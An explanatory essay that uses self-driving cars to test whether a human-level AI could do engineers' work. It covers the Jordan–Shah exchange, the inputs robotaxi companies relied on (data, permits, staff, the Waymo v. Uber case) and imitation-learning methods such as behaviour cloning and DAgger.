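# Could a human-level AI build self-driving cars by doing what human engineers do?

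## The question and the 2018 exchange that raised it

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the work of the driver. Engineers have worked on such cars for decades, and companies now run taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The cars have also become a test case in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). If researchers built a machine as intelligent as a person, could it build a self-driving car? The engineers who built the existing ones did so with human intelligence, which suggests that it could, but they also had resources such as test vehicles, recordings of traffic, colleagues, money and official permission to use the roads.

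The argument goes back to April 2018, when Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published the essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* on Medium. The Harvard Data Science Review reprinted it in its first issue a year later with eleven commentaries, and Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) describes that discussion for economists. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, responded within days of the original essay. He had just started a newsletter on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (Shah, 2018) summarised the essay on 23 April and added a paragraph of opinion, which contains both the objection and a possible answer to it.

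### Jordan's essay

Jordan first objects to the term "AI". Most of what the public calls AI is machine learning, by which he means algorithms that process data, make predictions and help people make decisions. A program can recommend books or flag a suspicious card payment without anything like the flexible thinking that the word "intelligence" suggests. The founders of the field in the 1950s had the bolder aim of building a machine with human-level intelligence, which Jordan calls human-imitative AI. Such a machine should seem to be one of us, mentally if not physically, though he admits that it is unclear what this might mean.

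He also describes two other aims. Intelligence augmentation uses computation and data to extend people's mental abilities. For example, a search engine adds to a person's memory, and a translation program lets her talk to more people. Intelligent infrastructure is his name for large systems of computation, data and physical things that serve people, such as a transport network. He puts self-driving cars in this last category.

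Jordan used a story from his own family to show the kind of problem he wanted engineers to attend to. In his account, quoted by Conversable Economist, a geneticist saw white spots around the heart of the fetus on an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy and put the risk of Down syndrome at one in 20. A conclusive test had roughly a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the one in 20 figure to a British study from a decade earlier and saw that the hospital's machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study. He concluded that the spots were probably noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and the child was healthy. The healthy birth is weak evidence that Jordan was right, since the odds favoured it anyway, but the geneticist's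 remark is better evidence. The medical system had carried a number from one setting to another with no check that it still applied, and Jordan complains that engineers have no settled principles for building such systems well.

Jordan argues that success in computer vision, speech recognition, game-playing and robotics is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for solving the problems of augmentation and infrastructure, and he defends each claim separately. In all four fields, researchers try to match something that people do. Machine learning had just had its most celebrated successes in these fields in 2018, so it was easy to suppose that progress on human-imitative AI would eventually solve those problems too.

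Jordan uses self-driving cars to argue that matching human abilities is not sufficient. To build them, he writes, engineers will have to solve a range of problems that may have little to do with human competencies, or with the lack of them. He expects road transport to end up closer to air-traffic control than to today's crowd of separate drivers. A machine might recognise a pedestrian as well as a person does, and understand a spoken address, but that would not settle how a city's vehicles should share the streets. The argument is convincing for vision and speech, but it is weaker for "human competencies" in general, because these include engineering as well as driving, and Jordan expects human engineers to solve the very problems he lists.

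He uses history to argue that human-imitative AI isn't necessary for the other two aims. He reports that some people think it includes those aims, because a machine with human intelligence would also be our best bet for solving their problems, but he finds little precedent for this. Civil engineering did not begin with a project to make an artificial bricklayer, and nobody who wanted chemical factories first created an artificial chemist and left it to work out how to build one. The history is right, and it shows that chemical factories can be built without artificial chemists. But human chemists designed those factories, so the example is no evidence that an artificial chemist would have failed at the job. If anything, it counts in favour of human intelligence.

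### The objection and its premises

Shah agreed with much of the essay. He thought the media exaggerated both the prospect of human intelligence in silicon and its risks, although he studied those risks himself. He also accepted that in the near future people would make progress on systems like self-driving cars without trying to give them human intelligence. But he disputed the claim about sufficiency. He asked why an AI with human intelligence could not just do whatever humans would do to build the cars (call this the replication objection). He then suggested an answer Jordan might give, that perhaps we do not know how to give the AI "all the data that humans have access to" (call this the data-access reply). Shah gave this answer one clause and wished that Jordan had engaged more with the argument.

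He put the objection as a question. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. Human engineers can build self-driving cars with the intelligence and the inputs they have.
2. A human-level AI has the intelligence of those engineers.
3. A human-level AI has the same inputs as those engineers. *(The data-access reply is a denial of this premise.)*
4. Whoever has the same intelligence and the same inputs can do the same work.

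Conclusion: a human-level AI can build self-driving cars.

"Inputs" here means everything an agent can see, use and try out, or "access" for short. This includes data files, records, colleagues, instruments, vehicles, roads, money and permission.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The premise that people can build self-driving cars was a forecast when Shah wrote. People have now largely done it, at least for taxis in certain cities, though not for the traffic system Jordan imagines. The premise that a human-level AI has human intelligence is true by definition, although one may ask how many humans it has to match, since no single engineer ever built a self-driving car. It is also hard to deny that equal intelligence with equal inputs can do equal work, unless a human body makes some of the difference, and in that case the body can be counted as an input.

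The remaining premise is that the AI and the engineers have equal inputs. Someone who gives the data-access reply accepts that the AI is as intelligent as the engineers but expects it to fail anyway, as a gifted engineer would fail in a locked room with no car. In that sense, however, human intelligence is not sufficient for humans either, so if the reply is used to defend Jordan, "not sufficient" is no longer a criticism of human-imitative AI in particular. To answer Shah, a defender of the reply has to explain why the AI would lack access that people have, and why it would continue to lack it. Engineers who are short of data collect more, and a human-level AI would presumably think of that too, but whether it could do so depends on vehicles, budgets and permits that other people control.

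Jordan's ultrasound story fits the data-access reply fairly well, though he told it for another purpose. He needed a statistician's training to doubt the figure, but he also needed the old study, the new machine's resolution and a geneticist who remembered when the machine had arrived. An equally able reasoner with only the picture and the one-in-20 figure would have had little evidence to work with.

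A later remark by Jordan also supports the data-access reply, though only up to a point. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, he said that the builders of the first chemical factories learned by trying to build things, and sometimes failed, rather than simply applying a finished science. If engineering works that way, engineers rely partly on the results of their own attempts, which nobody can give a machine in advance. But a machine that could make its own attempts would get its own results.

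### Where the two talk past each other

Shah summarizes Jordan as holding that human-like intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient. But Jordan's own sentence is about "success in these domains", meaning vision, speech, games and robotics. A program that takes dictation as well as a good secretary still cannot design a car. Shah instead supposes a complete agent that can do everything an engineer does with her mind, so both men can be right.

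If this is a misreading, Jordan's wording encouraged it. He had defined human-imitative AI as the pursuit of full human-level intelligence and then listed the four fields under that heading, so a reader can easily take progress in the fields for achievement of the aim. Jordan himself did not. AIhub records him telling Hanson that the game-playing systems of the AI company DeepMind were a parlour trick with beautiful mathematics underneath, and rejecting the idea that they pointed to a machine that could solve all other hard problems.

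The complete agent does appear in Jordan's essay, in the passage about the artificial chemist. But there he asks whether it would have been sensible to create the chemist first, which is a question about research strategy. One can think the plan foolish and still believe that an artificial chemist, once it existed, could design a factory. His later version makes it plainer that he objects to the waiting. He had read that the head of DeepMind wanted to solve intelligence and then let it solve other problems, and he told Hanson to imagine chemical engineers who waited for that before they had any factories. At least one early reader also read the essay practically. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, Wright (2018) presented it as a call for universities to bring the social sciences and the humanities into the work.

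Jordan has another argument that seems to bear on the complete agent. He writes that people reason badly about some things and did not evolve to make decisions on the scale that infrastructure requires, so a machine that imitated them would be a poor start. This does not undermine Shah's position, because human engineers have the same limits and get round them with statistics, computers and tests.

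The two also differ about what has to be built. Jordan dislikes the word "autonomous" and told Hanson that he wants things that communicate and cooperate, so by "self-driving cars" he means the traffic system. Shah seems to mean the car itself. A team could finish the car without finishing the system, but the replication objection still applies to the system, because if it is ever built, people will have built it.

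Shah and Jordan disagree less than they first seem to. Shah suspected that they disagreed about how close human-imitative AI was, or about when it becomes worthwhile to think about its risks. Jordan has not softened since. In October 2026 he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper Libération, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term, though he would not call the concept absurd. That is a view about what deserves public attention now, and it gives no reason to think that a human-level machine, if someone made one, would be unable to do engineering.

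### Copying people and matching them

"Doing what humans do" can mean copying drivers, by braking or steering when a person would, or doing the work of engineers, such as choosing the sensors, writing the software, running the trials, and finding out why the car stopped for a plastic bag. Shah clearly means the engineers' work. Evidence about machines that copy drivers does not apply to that work without further argument, because software could copy drivers perfectly without being able to build a self-driving car.

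The usual method for copying is imitation learning. Instruments record what a person, the demonstrator, could see and what she did while performing the task, and developers then adjust a system, the imitator, until it acts as she did. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the record is a list of pairs (o, a), each an observation and the action that went with it. The system learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Its policy π gives every action a probability for each observation, and developers train the system to maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over the list.

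Reinforcement learning can work without examples. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward r for the results, and training favours policies with a larger expected total, E[r₁ + r₂ + …]. That expression includes no human actions, so human skill doesn't limit how well the system can perform. Hanson illustrates the difference with a story recorded by AIhub. Gerry Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had built a backgammon program that learned from examples of play against Tesauro himself, and Hanson asked him what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro later let two networks play each other for about a month, then wrote to Hanson that the program was beating him and he did not know how. Backgammon is an easy case because losing a game does no harm and the rules determine who won, whereas a car cannot learn by crashing on public roads.

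An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn first by predicting text that people wrote and then, in many cases, by reinforcement learning. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, Stuart Russell, another Berkeley computer scientist, counted the AI agent, "something that can do things in the real world", among the main developments of the previous year. As the title indicates, he did not think such systems were near general human ability. Agents are still the existing systems most like the engineer Shah imagined, because they can run a test and read the outcome, which is a good part of an engineer's work.

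Jordan's term "human-imitative" is likely to cause another confusion. It sounds like "trained by imitation", but he uses it for the goal of human-level ability, which a system could reach by any method, not only by training on human examples. The statistician David Donoho was describing such training when he coined the phrase "recycled intelligence" in his commentary on Jordan's essay. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, he wrote that people record their own actions at some task, and a machine reuses the records to make decisions that score as well as theirs, or perhaps better, since the machine does not tire. Donoho warned that this adds nothing to the range of things humans can do and may produce systematically wrong answers. His example is the spellchecker, which is as likely to add mistakes to a careful speller's text as to remove them.

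The warning is sound for systems that can only recycle existing records. Shah's hypothetical AI can, by assumption, do what engineers do when the records run out, so the warning applies to it only if recycling turns out to be the only available way to build such an AI.

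## What people needed to build self-driving cars, and who can get it

### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funding agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars, and six finished. Many of the same people entered more than one race. They were no more intelligent in 2007 than in 2004, but they had their own failures to learn from, better laser sensors, and rival teams' published accounts.

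Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and began its own project in 2009. In 2016 the project became Waymo, a company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Progress was slower than its leaders had hoped. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a service counts as an autonomous taxi only if it has no safety driver, the public chooses the destination and pays, and ordinary human drivers share the streets. By his count, no trial anywhere had met even the first condition, and Waymo's trial in Phoenix admitted only 400 approved riders.

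Waymo opened driverless rides in Phoenix to the general public in October 2020. By February 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over those miles that drivers would have to report to the police. By December the total had passed seven million miles, and Waymo (2023) reported more than 700,000 driverless trips that year. Weekly paid rides then grew about tenfold, from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026).

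### Where the cars stood in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American competitors. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost 90% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It serves 15 metropolitan areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), or 13 according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

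Waymo also compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. It finds 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The company did the calculation itself, but it started from crash reports that it must file with the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, and it publishes enough for others to repeat the work. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. His doubt is fair for minor collisions, because people never report most of their own to the police, but it is harder to defend for serious injuries on city streets.

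Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have done worse. Waymo began freeway service in 2025 and suspended it in May 2026, after its cars drove into closed construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the fault and returned to the freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its taxis entered a closed work zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too, but the Los Angeles Times'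 *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that it still runs more than 1,000 cars on the surface streets of Los Angeles alone.

Tesla started later. It launched in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began offering rides without a monitor in January 2026. Its first safety report, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), gives 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, with no injuries or airbag deployments. That is just over one per cent of Waymo's distance, and it excludes every mile driven with a monitor, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). But Tesla may soon catch up in number of cars. In November, Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just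 had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the Texas register of driverless vehicles, but warned that registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders.

In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had all put driverless taxis on the road by 2025. So several groups in two countries have now built self-driving cars, and Shah's objection depends on people being able to do that. The cars still only drive within mapped areas and can't yet handle some kinds of road.

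### What went into them

The table lists what the builders used and how a newcomer could get it. Some inputs are public, some are private property, and some are in people's heads. A newcomer can get others only by acting in the world, through hiring, buying, driving or applying.

| Input | What it is for | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and open code | Methods for perception, prediction and planning | Public |
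| Recorded driving | Examples of traffic, for training and testing | A small part public, most of it private |
| Labels (notes that people add to recordings, such as "cyclist") | Training and checking the car's perception | Public for open datasets, otherwise private or for sale |
| Simulators | Trying out software without a road | Basic ones public, the leaders' own private |
| Sensors and vehicles | Seeing and moving | For sale, except private designs |
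| Test drivers | Taking over when the software fails | Only by acting: a firm must hire and train them |
| Closed courses | Rehearsing dangerous situations | Only by acting: a firm must build or rent them |
| Permits | Legal use of public roads | Only by acting: a firm must apply and satisfy a regulator |
| Crash and disengagement reports (a disengagement is a handover from software to test driver) | Learning how cars fail | Partly public, the detail often private |
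| Remote assistance | Helping a car that cannot proceed | Only by acting; the records are mostly private |
| Staff | Judgement and experience | In people's heads, and for hire |
| Money | All of the above | Private: owners or investors must agree |

Of the inputs listed, only papers and open code are fully available to anyone. Some of the others are available only to a team that already has cars on the road. For example, a company needs evidence from test driving to get a permit for commercial driverless service in California, and it needs permission before it can test. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), Waymo spent a decade documenting more than 13 million test miles in the state before it received that permit, while Tesla had logged 562 miles there since 2016.

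Public crash reports give outsiders limited help. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) found that Tesla had withheld all its crash descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro gave details. California publishes totals, but an engineer can learn little from them without knowing what each car's sensors recorded and what the car did. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) cites the state's dashboard as showing 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them with a Waymo vehicle.

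Companies were even more secretive about remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo's number for California has since become public because the state's utilities regulator collects it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops with remote help from July to September, or about one for every 200 miles driven. Competitors still cannot see what confused the cars.

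Engineers know how to copy recordings, labels and simulators to another computer, but the owners have no reason to let a rival do it. Shah's wording of the data-access reply, that we may not know how to give an AI the data, therefore misdescribes the obstacle for most of the table. An AI built by one of those owners could get access more easily. Alphabet owns both Waymo and the AI laboratory DeepMind, so its managers could decide to open Waymo's archive to their own AI. Shah's wording fits the knowledge in people's heads much better. Permits and test drives cannot be handed over as data. An AI might draft the permit application, but a company would have to sign it and take responsibility for the cars.

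### How much recorded driving is open to anyone

Researchers can download a good deal of recorded driving, though it is little compared with what the companies drive every day. The KITTI dataset, which researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released in 2012, has about six hours. The nuScenes dataset of 2019 has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours. BDD100K, from Berkeley, has 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each, or about 1,100 hours, but its sensor data is less detailed. Waymo has released about 570 hours of tracked traffic for research on predicting how road users move, and in 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia published about 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries. Some of these datasets have licences that forbid commercial use, so a company may study them but have no right to build a product on them.

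Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving a week, so the fleet matches the length of BDD100K in about an hour. Tesla's figure is larger still, because its customers do the driving. The Russian news report *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) puts it at more than 16 billion kilometres driven with the company's Full Self-Driving system, which a human driver must supervise.

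These figures are distances driven, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the sensor data the companies keep. They have reason to discard most of it, since one quiet street is much like another. The open collections are also more useful than their length suggests, because people have selected and labelled them. But length matters for rare events. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or about once every 13,000 hours at the same average speed. A thousand hours of ordinary driving would probably not contain one.

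### Waymo v. Uber

A lawsuit gives a sense of how much the private items in the table are worth. In February 2017, Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving project, had downloaded more than 14,000 files in December 2015. They included designs for lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Levandowski resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought later in 2016. Waymo grew more suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that looked much like Waymo's own.

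Uber denied that it had used the files. The trial opened in February 2018 and the companies settled on the fifth day, so no jury decided what Uber had gained. Waymo received 0.34 per cent of Uber's shares, then worth about 245 million dollars, and Uber promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. In a separate criminal case, Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret, a document that tracked the team's weekly progress, including its goals, measurements, and the technical problems it faced or had overcome.

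Trade-secret law protects specific information that its owner has kept secret. Engineers can still use their general skill and experience in their next job, and California doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people from joining a competitor. Secret information is hard to separate from general experience. Before the trial, the judge, William Alsup, asked whether an engineer was supposed to have a lobotomy before changing employers. Levandowski could have returned every file and still remembered which lidar designs had worked poorly for his team.

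A human-level AI could read 14,000 files far faster than Uber's engineers could, but it would not get Levandowski's memories, and much of what engineers know is never written down. The division between written and unwritten knowledge isn't sharp, though. The weekly document recorded what had gone wrong and what the team did about it, which usually stays in people's heads. A newcomer, whether a person or a machine, can copy more from a company that writes more down.

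Uber hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015 and employed Levandowski until it dismissed him in 2017, but it never ran a driverless service of its own making. This is only weak evidence that neither files nor people are enough, because Uber denied having the files and then promised not to use what was in them, and its programme ran into other trouble within weeks of the settlement.

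### Teams without the leader's data

If the replication objection is right, capable people with enough resources can repeat what Waymo did. Other companies have tried without Waymo's recordings, with mixed results.

Several of the best-known attempts ended even though each had billions of dollars in funding. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber stopped testing for months. At the end of 2020, while trying to become profitable, it handed its self-driving unit over to Aurora, a younger company. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off and that it would invest in driver assistance. Apple ended its car project in 2024 after about ten years, without ever showing a car or publicly giving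 a reason.

The fourth, Cruise, got furthest. General Motors bought it in 2016, and by August 2023 it had permission to charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco. That October, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise failed as a business, but it is at least a partial success for Shah's purposes, because its engineers built cars that carried paying passengers without a driver.

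Other followers are still operating. Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a vehicle with no steering wheel. Tesla and the Chinese companies run driverless taxis. Aurora runs driverless trucks and plans to add 200 more by the end of 2026, according to Land Line. None of these companies needed Waymo's archive, but each had to record its own data. The data-access reply is therefore wrong if it means that a newcomer needs the leader's data, but it may be right that a newcomer needs comparable data and the cars and permits to collect it.

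The followers also started with some experience. Chris Urmson had led Google's project before he co-founded Aurora. One founder of Argo came from Google's project and the other from Uber's, and a founder of Pony.ai had worked at Google. These founders brought their experience with them even where they left the files behind. A real test would need a team without such veterans, and an AI that had only read the published papers would be closer to that team than to Aurora.

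Tesla is the closest thing to a test of whether the amount of data is decisive. No competitor has published a larger figure for distance driven, yet Tesla began offering rides without a monitor more than five years after Waymo did. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (2026) that Tesla's cars in the Bay Area still carry supervising drivers because of California's rules. Tesla's delay shows that a large amount of driving data is not sufficient. But Tesla also chose to use cameras without lidar, and its recordings come from customers' cars rather than from test vehicles with richer sensors. Those choices may explain the delay, so it may be weak evidence about how much the amount of data matters.

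The same difficulty affects every comparison between these companies. Isolating the effect of data would require two teams with the same money, staff, management and years of work, only one of which had the leader's recordings, and no such pair exists. The companies that stopped also lost the chance to collect more data, so having little data may be a result of failure as well as a cause. Some companies may have lacked demand rather than data, since a car can work and still cost more to run than passengers will pay. The reasons companies gave for stopping were also partly meant for investors. An owner who says the market is too far off may privately have concluded that the engineers were stuck, and outsiders cannot tell.

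### Jordan's air-traffic-control forecast

Jordan expected road transport to end up closer to air-traffic control. Air-traffic controllers follow every aircraft in their airspace, whoever owns it, and give instructions that pilots must normally obey. In 2026, no common controller keeps cars apart on the road. Waymo's software drives each car using what that car's own sensors detect, among human drivers and other companies' robotaxis.

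Remote assistance is the closest thing self-driving cars have to a control tower, but Waymo rejects even a comparison with airline dispatchers, who monitor flights. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo says these agents do not watch the cars continuously but respond when a car requests help, and that the software can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla allows more remote control. Its staff can drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour, according to Markey's office.

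Waymo has an interest in making the human role sound small, and remote agents' advice can matter a great deal. Federal investigators found that one of its cars illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Even so, helping one car through a difficult situation is quite different from organising the traffic, as a controller does.

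Each company has some central control over its cars. Waymo decides where its cars wait and which one to send to a rider, and it could withdraw the whole fleet from freeways in every state at once. It isn't obvious that this control makes traffic more orderly. Hubbard calculates that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California from July to September were driven without a rider, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before, and suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

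In 2019, Brooks made a forecast close to Jordan's. He expected that capable self-driving cars would probably need changes to the roads, and communication between vehicles, either directly or through a central exchange. He also correctly predicted that the first services would keep to limited areas. The changes to the roads have mostly not happened. Engineers built a substitute for the driver and put it on existing streets, so their work has had more to do with human competencies than Jordan expected.

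He gave no date, however. A connected system might help with failures like those on the freeway. If a highway agency sent every closure directly to the cars, in a form their software had to obey, it could keep them out of a work zone even when their cameras misread the cones. Human drivers usually manage without such a service. Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can recognise a work zone for themselves, as one would expect of a human driver.

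## Copying drivers: what recorded driving can teach

Engineers can record people driving and train a system to imitate them. This is attractive because most adults can demonstrate good driving, while hardly anyone could write down the rules for it. Researchers have tried it since the late 1980s, and they now understand fairly well why it works on ordinary stretches of road and why it has trouble elsewhere.

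### Behaviour cloning step by step

In behaviour cloning, the system that learns to predict the driver's actions is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights (θ for short). Developers train it to minimise a loss, which is the earlier sum of log-probabilities with its sign reversed, so a lower value means a closer fit to the recordings:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

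The sum runs over all recorded moments i. If the driver braked and the network had given braking a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.1 to the loss. With a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training goes through the recordings many times, changing the weights a little each time to lower the loss. For an action that is a number, such as a steering angle, developers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles instead. Both losses measure only how closely the network matches the driver. A departure from the recording that would hit a cyclist adds no more to the loss than any other departure to which the network gave the same probability.

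ALVINN, a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, is the classic early case, although its first version did not learn from a driver. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because collecting enough real ones seemed like too much work. The van then followed a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a person's driving next, but he foresaw that it would also need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a good driver rarely provides.

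A later paper, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes how he dealt with this. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel picture and had 30 outputs, each representing a steering direction. While a person drove the van at about four miles an hour, the computer made 14 extra pictures from every camera image, showing the view as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to the left or right of its true position, in steps of 25 centimetres. It paired each extra picture with the driver's steering, corrected for the van's apparent displacement.

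Pomerleau's second problem was that a long straight stretch made the network forget how to take curves. He kept 200 pictures and replaced 15 at each step, the ten that the network handled best and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of this training, or roughly a third of a mile, the network could drive on parts of the road it had not been trained on. It reached 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, and drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it came to a difficult intersection.

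Only one in 15 of the training pictures showed a position the van had really been in. Pomerleau used geometry to generate the other 14 and the steering that went with them. ALVINN learned to follow a road from the driver's example, but Pomerleau added the examples of steering back on course because he realized the driver wouldn't provide them.

### How small errors add up

When a car is driven by a network, one error can lead to a larger one, because each action affects what the camera sees next. A program that reads handwritten digits doesn't have this problem, since misreading one digit doesn't make the next one harder to read. If a network trained to copy a human driver steers slightly too far left, the car ends up in a place where that driver never was. The network has fewer examples to go by there and will probably make a larger error, which takes the car even further from the recorded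 driving.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Their bound is

J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total penalty for a drive, where each decision gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). T is the number of decisions in the drive. ε is the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into. Developers can estimate ε from recordings held out of training, without letting the imitator drive.

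A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has T = 6,000 decisions. If an imitator errs once in 10,000 decisions, ε = 0.0001 and T²ε = 36,000,000 × 0.0001 = 3,600. The largest possible loss over the whole drive is 6,000, so an imitator that agrees with the demonstrator 99.99 per cent of the time could still do as badly as possible for more than half the drive.

The expected cost reaches this figure exactly if the imitator makes all its errors on the first decision, going wrong there in 60 per cent of drives, and never recovers. Its error rate averaged over 6,000 decisions is then 0.0001, and its expected cost is 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive and the imitator still never recovers, the expected cost is about 1,490. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that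 the bound is tight, so some problems really are this bad and no better general guarantee is possible from ε alone.

Errors on real roads usually do less harm than the bound allows. A car that drifts 20 centimetres to one side can still detect the lane markings, and most small errors shrink on their own. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular car will drive, but it does explain why a low error rate on recordings is weak evidence of safe driving.

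### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects examples of the situations that the imitator itself gets into:

1. The demonstrator drives, and the developers train a first imitator on the recordings.
2. The imitator drives. For every situation it reaches, the demonstrator says what she would have done there.
3. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
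4. They repeat the second and third steps many times, and keep the imitator that does best in a final test.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also make some of the decisions herself, so that a poor first imitator doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

The guarantee becomes

J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations collected in N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and an error rate of 0.0001 again, uTε_N is 0.6, against 3,600 for plain cloning. (The constant comes on top, and the paper does not give its size.) The drive length now appears once instead of being squared, because the imitator has learned what to do after its own mistakes.

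The comparison is less favourable to DAgger than it looks, for two reasons. First, ε_N covers the imitator's blunders as well as normal driving, so it is harder to keep at 0.0001 than ε was. Second, u depends on the road. If the demonstrator would need five seconds to return the car to its lane, one error can spoil 50 decisions, and the term rises to 30. If the error puts the car under a lorry, nobody can recover from it, so u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

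DAgger is also awkward to use with human teachers. Someone has to let a half-trained car drift towards the kerb, and someone has to say how they would have steered it at thousands of moments when they weren't in control. In simulation, a program can do this work. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used a teacher program that had learned without human examples and could read the exact position of every road user from the simulator. The student program saw only camera-like images. It controlled all the cars in the scene, and the teacher supplied the path the teacher would have taken from each car's current position.

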